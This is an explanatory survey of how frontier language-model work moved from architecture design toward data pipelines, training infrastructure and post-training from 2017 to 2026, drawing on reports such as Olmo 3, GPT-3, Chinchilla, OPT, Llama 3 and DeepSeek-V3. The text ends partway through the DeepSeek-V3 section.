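# How frontier AI work moved from architecture research to data, infrastructure and post-training, 2017 to 2026

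## The parts of building a frontier model, and three meanings of a shift in the work

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models that are among the most capable of their time. Building one involves designing the network, gathering and cleaning trillions of words, keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, and training the resulting model further until it is useful.

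A common account holds that the emphasis of this work shifted between 2017 and 2026 from inventing network designs to data, large training systems and the later stages of training. In *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook written at Google DeepMind, Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) recall that various designs were competing five years earlier, whereas the field now mostly uses one, the Transformer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) credits data with most of the improvement, and points out that Qwen3, an Alibaba model of 2025, has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023. Whether they are right depends on what one means by a shift, which is easier to settle after looking at the work itself.

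### Tokens, parameters and attention

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in those layers, mostly entries in large matrices that multiply the vectors. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the loss measures how little probability it gave the correct token. An optimizer then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

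The architecture is the design of the network: its layers, how they connect, and how information moves between positions in a text. In the Transformer, published in 2017, attention moves this information. Each position produces a query, a key and a value by multiplying its vector by learned matrices. The better a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more of the earlier position's value it receives. In "Marie took her coat because she", the position of "she" can receive information from "Marie" this way. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. They hold most of the parameters, 56 billion of the 70 billion in Meta's Llama 3 70B, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the same textbook.

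Many recent models replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family from the Institute of Foundation Models, has 192 experts in most layers and sends each token through eight, plus one that all tokens share. It has about 376 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables and uses fewer than 24 billion of them for each token.

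### From raw web text to a released model

Frontier labs do not publish full accounts of how they build a model, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its Olmo 3 is smaller and weaker than the best commercial models, though it went through the same broad stages as larger ones.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, kept most of Olmo 2's architecture. They doubled the length of text the model handles in pre-training to 8,192 tokens and, to keep running costs down, restricted attention in three of every four layers to a window of 4,096 tokens. Developers commonly start from another team's proven design. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the first Qwen models started from Llama's architecture and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's. Architecture researchers propose a change, train small models with and without it, and check that the gain holds at larger sizes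 without slowing computation. This kind of experiment, which changes one component and holds the rest fixed, is called an ablation.

Preparing the data was a much longer job. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages such as page headers, leaving 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number. Classifiers then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality.

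To decide how much of each kind of data to use, the team trained many tiny models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted result. It also repeated the best documents several times and dropped the worst. People who work on data write these filters and classifiers, read samples of the output, and run the mixture experiments. The Hugging Face team that trained SmolLM3 calls data curation by far the most influential aspect of training.

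Pre-training is the long run in which the model learns to predict the next token. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, spending 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Infrastructure engineers write the software that splits the work across chips, find faults, and restart the run after crashes. At the team's measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the run should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours, but it took about 977,000. Crashes and other engineering trouble account for most or all of the difference, which is roughly a fifth of the chip-hours used.

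Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller amount of better text. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposes defining it as any phase between pre-training and post-training, usually with more specialised data than pre-training and more data than post-training. For Olmo 3, the team did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and merged the results into one model. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, so that it could handle longer text. Staff working on this stage test candidate data sources one at a time, then test whole mixtures.

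Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. The Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) first trained its model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to prefer the better of two answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, to a mathematics problem for example, and the result is the reward. People working on post-training collect problems, write the checking programs and search for settings that work. The Olmo team ran each stage several times because theory gives little guidance on the settings. The K2-Horizon team used a more elaborate method for its largest model. It trained five separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, for search and tool use among other things, merged their parameters in a few minutes, and fine-tuned the merged model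 on what it still did badly.

Throughout this work, evaluation staff choose tests, keep test questions out of the training data, and work out which small-scale results to trust. The last task is hard because small models score no better than chance on many tests of mathematics and code. The Olmo team therefore looked at how much probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, which changes well before the test score does. Before release, developers also check a model for safety and adapt it to run cheaply.

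Frontier model work is divided among specialist teams, but a single problem can involve several of them. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes separate data, infrastructure, training and evaluation teams behind a model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The data went through six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, and the infrastructure code went through more than 130 versions. One fault appeared in the training metrics as an uneven load across experts, but its cause was an infrastructure change interacting with the optimizer's settings. No single team had enough evidence to find the cause. The teams also could not repeat the full training run to test a guess, since a run takes months and most projects can afford only one.

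### Counting the compute

Developers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, also from the DeepMind textbook, contains a derivation of the usual rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes another 4 FLOP per parameter, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. One computes the corrections to the layer's parameters, and the other computes the signal sent to the previous layer. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about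 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule counts only the active parameters. The estimate for the largest K2-Horizon model is therefore 6 × 23.6 billion active parameters × 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 376 billion parameters would overstate it sixteenfold. The rule also ignores the computation for matching queries with keys, which grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with vectors of about 8,000 numbers, this computation dominates only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning needs an extra term because the model must generate the answers it trains on. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses 2 × parameters × generated tokens for this term.

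Under the rule, a lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so a lab with four times the compute should double both.

The rule leaves out everything except the final run. Hugging Face used 276,480 chip-hours on the main pre-training run of SmolLM3 and another 161,280 on ablations, a restart and debugging.

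### Three things a shift could mean

The first possible meaning, (a), is that effort moved, with people, compute and money going to different parts of the job. Effort can be measured in several ways. Training the base model took over 90 percent of the compute in Olmo 3's development, while post-training filled about 9 of the 56 days between the start of the 32-billion-parameter run and the evaluation of the finished model. Neither figure measures how many people worked on each part. The stages also overlap. Both the Olmo and the K2-Horizon teams put material that once belonged to post-training, such as instructions and worked reasoning, into mid-training, so a count by stage can miss a change in the kind of work.

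Meaning (b) is that improvement came from different sources than before. This is Millidge's claim, and it is much harder to check, as *No Second Run* shows. After 1 trillion training tokens, the average test score was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. Data and training recipe changed together each time, so the team could not attribute the gain to any one fix. Across the field, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* names better data and a few innovations that help more at larger scale as the likely main sources of improvement. Scale itself is another candidate, since MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to it.

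Meaning (c) is that published work changed. Publication is a poor guide to the other two, because labs choose what to disclose. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied a fixed set of criteria to 41 accounts of pre-training. Of these, 37 gave the size of the training data adequately, but only three gave its make-up by subject and two its make-up by language. The published record therefore shows how much text went into training, but little about how developers chose it.

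A shift in one of these senses can happen without a shift in the others. A hypothetical lab has 100 people, with 60 on data, 35 on infrastructure and post-training, and 5 on architecture. In one year, the data work cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.5 (called a compute-equivalent gain), and the architecture team finds a new form of attention that cuts it by a factor of 3. If the gains multiply, the total is 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, architecture accounts for 73 percent of that gain with 5 percent of the staff. The lab publishes the attention design but keeps its data recipe secret. The next year, the architecture team finds nothing and all the gain comes from data. The main source of improvement has shifted from architecture to data, although nobody has changed jobs.

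So architecture can still matter when data teams are large, and a new architecture can appear without researchers moving back to that work. DeepSeek (2026) lists a new hybrid attention design first among the innovations of its V4 model, so architecture work has not stopped. This doesn't show how many people do that work or how much they gain from it.

The distinction matters for tests that use problems from academic papers to measure whether AI systems can do AI research. Meaning (a) bears on whether these problems resemble the work AI researchers do, (b) on whether solving them would speed up progress, and (c) on whether papers are a fair sample of the problems in AI research.

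### The period in outline, and the evidence

Several of the dates below come from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model progress.

| Year | Milestones |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer |
| 2018–2020 | BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla, InstructGPT, ChatGPT |
| 2023 | GPT-4, Llama |
| 2024 | OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Olmo 3 |
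| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (April); Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 (July); K2-Horizon (November) |

Technical reports on models like these cover what developers used and were willing to disclose, so they are direct evidence of what labs published but only indirect evidence of where labs put their effort. Staff credits and accounts of compute use are better evidence of effort, though job labels are coarse and few labs release either. Insiders may well know where their own company's gains came from, but they have commercial reasons to keep quiet or to promote whatever they work on.

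Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), researchers changed the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and kept the training recipe as close to the original as they could, though they doubled the batch size in mid-training. Differences between the two models are therefore mostly due to design, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would persist with a hundred times the compute. Statistical comparisons of many released models reach frontier scale, but they rest on correlations and on guesses about undisclosed compute. Epoch AI found that the error bars on published estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. For post-training, it found too little public compute data to work out a trend, so the evidence there has to come mostly from experiments on individual models.

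## Technical reports from 2017 to 2022: from new architectures to large training runs

In 2017, the papers behind the main language models mostly discussed design problems. By 2022, they were discussing web data, how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, and hardware failures.

### The Transformer and automated architecture search

Before 2017, the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one position at a time and carry a summary forward. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so the network makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and let attention alone move information between positions. During training, the Transformer processes all positions of a sentence together, and any two positions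 are a single step apart. Its central operation is:

**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K scores every query against every key. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V takes a weighted average of the values. The division by √d is typical of the design work. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a score has variance d, so longer vectors tend to produce more extreme scores. "Attention Is All You Need" suggests that extreme scores leave almost no signal for adjusting the parameters, and the division corrects for this.

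The note on the eight authors' contributions in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) is almost entirely about design and code. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence, Noam Shazeer proposed scaling by √d and using several attention heads side by side, and Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants". In a table of some of these variants, using a single attention head lowered the model's BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, by 0.9 points, while learned position codes did about as well as fixed ones. The paper describes its training data, a standard public set of translated sentences, in one paragraph. The largest model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs (graphics processors) and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 BLEU.

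Others at Google were trying to automate this kind of design. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) represents a network's design as a string of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. A small recurrent network, the controller, generates the string. The software then builds the network the string describes, trains it on CIFAR-10 (a set of small labelled pictures), and measures its accuracy on 5,000 pictures not used to train it. The controller's reward is the cube of that accuracy. Reinforcement learning makes the controller more likely to choose the features of better-than-average designs, and the cycle repeats.

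The search went through 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best design had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design and 3.46% for the best human design. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, but *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, gives two weeks.

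Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for a small building block instead of a whole network. Their controller picks two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. It does this five times per block, and the full network, NASNet, stacks copies of the block in an arrangement the researchers fixed in advance. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days. On ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures, NASNet beat the best published human design by 1.2 percentage points with 28% less computation. Picking at random from the same options did only slightly worse than the trained controller, so much of the gain seems to have come from the researchers' choice of options.

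The Evolved Transformer (2019) was the first such search to start from the Transformer, according to *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022). It used an evolutionary algorithm. *MUFASA* (2021), a later search for networks that read health records, gives the steps of one such algorithm:

1. Make a population of randomly altered Transformers.
2. Draw a few of them, copy the best, and alter the copy.
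3. Train the copy and score it.
4. Draw a few more, and replace the worst of them with the copy.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Searching for architectures automatically is expensive because each candidate has to be trained separately. The Evolved Transformer search used 200 of Google's TPU chips and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). The same paper describes a method that costs about $1,250 per search.

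Architecture research could use far more compute than training the models it was meant to improve. The largest Transformer of 2017 took 28 GPU-days to train, while Zoph and Le's search took 400 times as many, even on the lower estimate. The Transformer figure excludes discarded variants, and its GPUs were newer than those Zoph and Le used.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the filtering of the web

OpenAI built GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) on the hand-designed Transformer, keeping only the half that generates text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 except that some layers use sparse attention, in which each position draws on only part of the text. The number of parameters grew from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training GPT-3 on 300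 billion tokens took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much as training the largest Transformer of 2017.

GPT-3 was new mainly because it could often carry out a task after being given a few examples in its input, without further training. The GPT-3 paper has about half a page on architecture and nearly 20 pages of test results.

The data took more work than for GPT-2, whose developers had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up. That gave 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which was too little for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues turned to Common Crawl and cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They trained a classifier to tell GPT-2's web pages, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages, and used it to give every page a score between 0 and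 1. They then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. With the distribution they used, the chance of keeping a page works out as:

**chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹**

For GPT-3's training data, a Common Crawl page that scored 0.9 for resemblance to the reference texts had about a 42% chance of being kept, a page that scored 0.5 about 3%, and a page that scored 0 about 0.2%. This random selection let in some pages unlike the reference texts, which a fixed cut-off would have excluded. OpenAI also removed near-copies and added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of GPT-2's web page dataset. Filtered Common Crawl made up 82% of the resulting tokens but only 60% of those used in training, while Wikipedia was used more than three times over.

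A bug left some test questions in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team estimated the effect on the scores.

Of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, at least 13 worked on the training software or computing clusters. Two collected and filtered the data, and two contributed the sparse attention. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* compared models of GPT-3's size to particle accelerator experiments, which also need many people with different skills.

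Brown and colleagues quote critics who pointed out that doubling a model's size had recently added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The critics concluded that much more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the best score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when its input included examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. This was good evidence against the critics' view on this test, though the last 10 points came from the examples and the format as well as from size.

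### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

OpenAI had reason to expect that a much larger model would work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

**L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076**

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, and N₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The loss fell in the same way with more data and more compute. The authors said they had no theory to explain this.

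They also found that changing the network's shape (its depth, width and number of attention heads) made little difference to the loss when the number of parameters was held fixed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers.

Architecture still matters. These experiments changed only the proportions of a single architecture, the Transformer. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a widely used kind of recurrent network, which matched Transformers on the first tokens of a text but did worse on later ones. Even a 3% difference in loss is considerable because the curve is so flat. By the formula above, making it up takes almost 1.5 times as many parameters.

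"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was most influential for its advice on how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about five times as large but only about twice as much text, and stated that "big models may be more important than big data". It also noted that its formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to support the predicted loss.

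Other developers built larger models without using much more text. GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher have between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and all trained on about 300 billion tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, DeepMind trained more than 400 models to check Kaplan and colleagues' advice, and found that it rested partly on a flaw in their experiments. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, normally shrinks over a run, and the model does best if the rate finishes shrinking as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and read off losses partway through. Those losses were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached, which skewed the estimates toward larger models. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

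In one of its three methods, the DeepMind team fixed a compute budget and trained models of different sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text, so the lowest loss fell in between. Across nine budgets, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. An exponent near 0.5 means that parameters and text grow at the same rate, about threefold each for ten times the compute.

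Another method fitted a formula to all the results:

**L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and by limited training text. This method gave an exponent of 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, disputes the original confidence intervals but not the broad conclusion that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

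To test the prediction, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
| Width (numbers per vector) | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
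| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The two models have the same basic architecture and used text from the same collection, so most of the gain probably came from the new balance. The test was not perfectly controlled, because the team also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the mixture of texts, and it had only these two models to compare at that scale.

Chinchilla made data a more pressing problem. The paper estimated that a model of Gopher's size needed around 6 trillion tokens, about 20 times what Gopher was trained on, and predicted that the extra text would help only if its quality was high. Developers have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 170. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training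 budget, and that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### Keeping a large run going: PaLM and OPT-175B

Google trained PaLM (2022), a model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPU chips. Google reported that the calculations the model requires used about 46% of the chips' theoretical peak, and estimated the same share at 21% for GPT-3 and 33% for Gopher. Going from 21% to 46% on the same chips would let a lab do more than twice as much training in the same time, without changing the model's design. Part of the difference between these models will have come from the chips themselves, though.

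PaLM's loss also jumped about 20 times during training. Each time, the team went back to a saved copy from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The jumps apparently resulted from the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the model, rather than bad data alone, because the same batches caused no jump when the team fed them to a different saved copy. The developers of the Falcon models later used much the same remedy, skipping a billion tokens each time, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

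Meta published the fullest account of such trouble. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match GPT-3 with a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and to publish their training logbook along with the model. They mostly copied GPT-3's architecture and settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They also left out parts of a public text collection because these had made a small test model less stable.

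Meta's training run used 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs and lasted about two months. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70-plus automatic ones, an average of about one restart every 14 hours. In a manual restart, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites Meta's records of more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

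The loss also diverged several times, rising without coming back down. Zhang and colleagues usually went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. They learned to choose a copy without warning signs, such as unusually large numbers in the network's last layer. Some fixes were guesses, such as a simpler optimizer, which they tried and then dropped for the original when progress stalled.

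The run peaked at 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU, or 47% of the maximum that Nvidia lists for the chip. Training on 300 billion tokens at that speed should have taken about 25 days, or 33 if the operation count includes calculations that the software repeats to save memory. Restarts, lost progress and slower stretches would account for the rest of the two months.

Training went more smoothly for the international team behind *BLOOM* (2022), a model similar in size to OPT-175B. The team had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs and a single loss spike, from which the model quickly recovered. Hardware restarts were two to five times as frequent per chip for OPT-175B, so the number of chips does not explain the whole difference. Developers rarely publish complete logbooks, as *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) points out, so it is hard to know which run was more typical.

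### "The Bitter Lesson" and an objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on scale in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had at first improved their programs by building in their own knowledge of the problem. In his account, search and learning, which are general methods that improve with more compute, later did far better.

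The same month, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the successful systems still depended on human design. Convolutional networks, for example, can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people built that ability into their structure. In his view, people were now applying their ingenuity to network design and data collection instead of hand-written rules, and Sutton was overlooking this.

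The language-model papers give some support to both. GPT-3 improved greatly on GPT-2 with almost the same architecture, as Sutton would have predicted. The Transformer fits his essay too, since it dropped the built-in assumption that a network should read in order and so makes better use of parallel chips. But someone had to invent it, and the LSTM results suggest that scaling up the older design would have used compute less effectively. Chinchilla is even harder to reconcile with a simple reading of Sutton. It beat Gopher with the same compute because people had worked out a better way to use it.

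### What the papers support

The number of authors and chips grew quickly over these years, though unevenly.

| Model | Year | Authors of the paper | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 8 GPUs |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | GPUs, number not given |
| Gopher | 2021 | more than 60 | 4,096 TPUs |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 22 | TPUs, number not given |
| PaLM | 2022 | more than 60 | 6,144 TPUs |
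| OPT-175B | 2022 | 19 | 992 GPUs |

These figures exaggerate any move from design to engineering, because they compare different kinds of paper. Vaswani and colleagues presented one idea, whereas the GPT-3 paper describes a whole system. Google's 2016 paper on its translation system, which also had 31 authors, is a fairer comparison for the GPT-3 paper. When Zoph and Le tested one of their designs in that system, they used 96 GPUs for training. Large engineering teams therefore existed before the Transformer, and the clearer change by 2022 is in the size of the training runs.

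Architecture research also continued. By 2021 Google had published mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters. Brown and colleagues called recent algorithmic innovation in language models "enormous" and thought GPT-3 would very likely have benefited from it. They left it out partly to keep a very large model simple to build. Zhang and colleagues were cautious for a similar reason. An untested design is a serious risk in a run that a team cannot repeat, so the largest models may use conservative architectures even while research on new ones thrives.

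The papers are weakest as evidence of what caused the improvements. OpenAI changed model size, data and training length together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that PaLM generally did better than other models even allowing for its size, and speculated that this was mainly due to better and more varied data. Of these comparisons, only the one between Chinchilla and Gopher comes close to isolating a cause at full scale, in this case the balance between parameters and training text.

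## Technical reports from 2023 to 2026: data pipelines, training clusters and continued architecture changes

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 is the strongest published evidence for the common account that frontier work moved away from architecture research. Meta's engineers kept a design close to the 2017 Transformer and put their work into data and scale. Five months later DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, described a model with a quite different architecture that did about as well as Llama 3 or better on several standard tests, with less than a tenth of the compute.

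### Llama 3: a standard Transformer with better data

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times as much as GPT-3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta says it chose a dense Transformer, in which every token passes through all the parameters, over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. It avoided the more complex kinds of reinforcement learning in post-training for similar reasons.

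The few changes to the architecture mostly make the model more efficient to run or better with long texts. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this key-value cache grows with every token. In Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, each set of keys and values serves 16 attention heads, so the cache is 16 times smaller than if every head had its own. Meta also enlarged the vocabulary, which raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same number of tokens holds 24% more text.

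Meta attributes its gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better, more varied data and larger scale. This is plausible because the architecture hardly changed, but the gains don't show how much a better architecture would have added.

Meta prepared its web data in roughly these steps:

1. Drop sites with unsafe or adult content, or with a lot of personal information.
2. Extract the text of each page with a custom parser. The parser preserves mathematics and code, and keeps the text descriptions attached to images because many sites show formulas as images.
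3. Remove duplicates. Keep only the latest version of each web address, remove near-identical documents, and delete any line that appears more than six times in a group of 30 million documents.
4. Apply simple rules to catch repeated log messages, pages full of swear words, and pages with a very unusual mix of tokens.
5. Score the remaining pages with quality classifiers, and find pages with code and mathematics using classifiers of their own.
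6. Decide how much of each kind of text to use.

Staff settled many of these choices by experiment. They saw in samples that deleting repeated lines removed good text along with website menus, but models trained on the result did much better, so they kept the rule. They built some of the quality classifiers with the help of Meta's previous model, Llama 2. The team described what a good document should be like and had Llama 2 judge a set of pages against the description, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those judgements with less compute.

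Meta's team used small models to predict which data mixture would work best, much as the Olmo team later did, and then trained a larger model on the best candidate to check the prediction. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta kept adjusting it during training, for example by adding mathematics and recent web pages.

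At the end of pre-training, the team lowered the learning rate to zero while giving the model more of its best data, a step called annealing. The team also used annealing to test new datasets with little compute. They annealed a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. In another experiment, annealing on practice problems from two mathematics tests improved the small model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. It did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model, so some data improvements found at small scale disappear at full size.

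The team chose the size of the largest model by repeating the Chinchilla experiment on its own data. Its biggest test run used 10²² FLOP, and the team extrapolated to 3,800 times that compute, which gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio.

### An interruption every three hours

Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The software divided the work by splitting individual matrices, the stack of layers, long texts and batches of data. Splitting a matrix requires the most communication, so Meta kept the pieces of each matrix within a single server, where the links are fastest. The chips ran at 38 to 43% of their theoretical peak.

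All the chips have to finish each training step together, so one faulty chip can stop the entire job. Over 54 days Meta logged 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419, about one every three hours, had these causes:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of host machines | 32 | 8% |
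| Other | 30 | 7% |

Meta gives the GPU share as 58.7%, but its own counts add up to 64%.

Llama 3's training run needed significant manual intervention only three times, because software handled the other failures. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Interruptions per chip were three to four times rarer than for OPT-175B in 2022, although Llama 3 also had newer hardware.

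Chips that still worked but ran slowly were harder to find than broken ones, and a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others. The team wrote tools to narrow down which chips were slow. It also noticed that midday heat changed training speed by 1 to 2%. When all the chips paused or restarted together, the data centre's power use could change suddenly by tens of megawatts.

### DeepSeek-V3: an architecture designed around its chips

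DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of Llama 3's total. The model is still a Transformer, but DeepSeek redesigned its attention and feed-forward layers.

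Its multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had tried out in its previous model, shrinks the key-value cache by compressing keys and values together:

**c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c**

Here h is a token's vector of 7,168 numbers, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices, and c is a compressed vector of 512 numbers. The model stores c, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position, and derives the keys and values for all 128 attention heads from them. Ordinary attention with the same heads would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention stores 576, or 57 times fewer, and DeepSeek reports that it performs about as well. Llama 3, which shares keys and values between heads, stores 2,048 per token in each layer.

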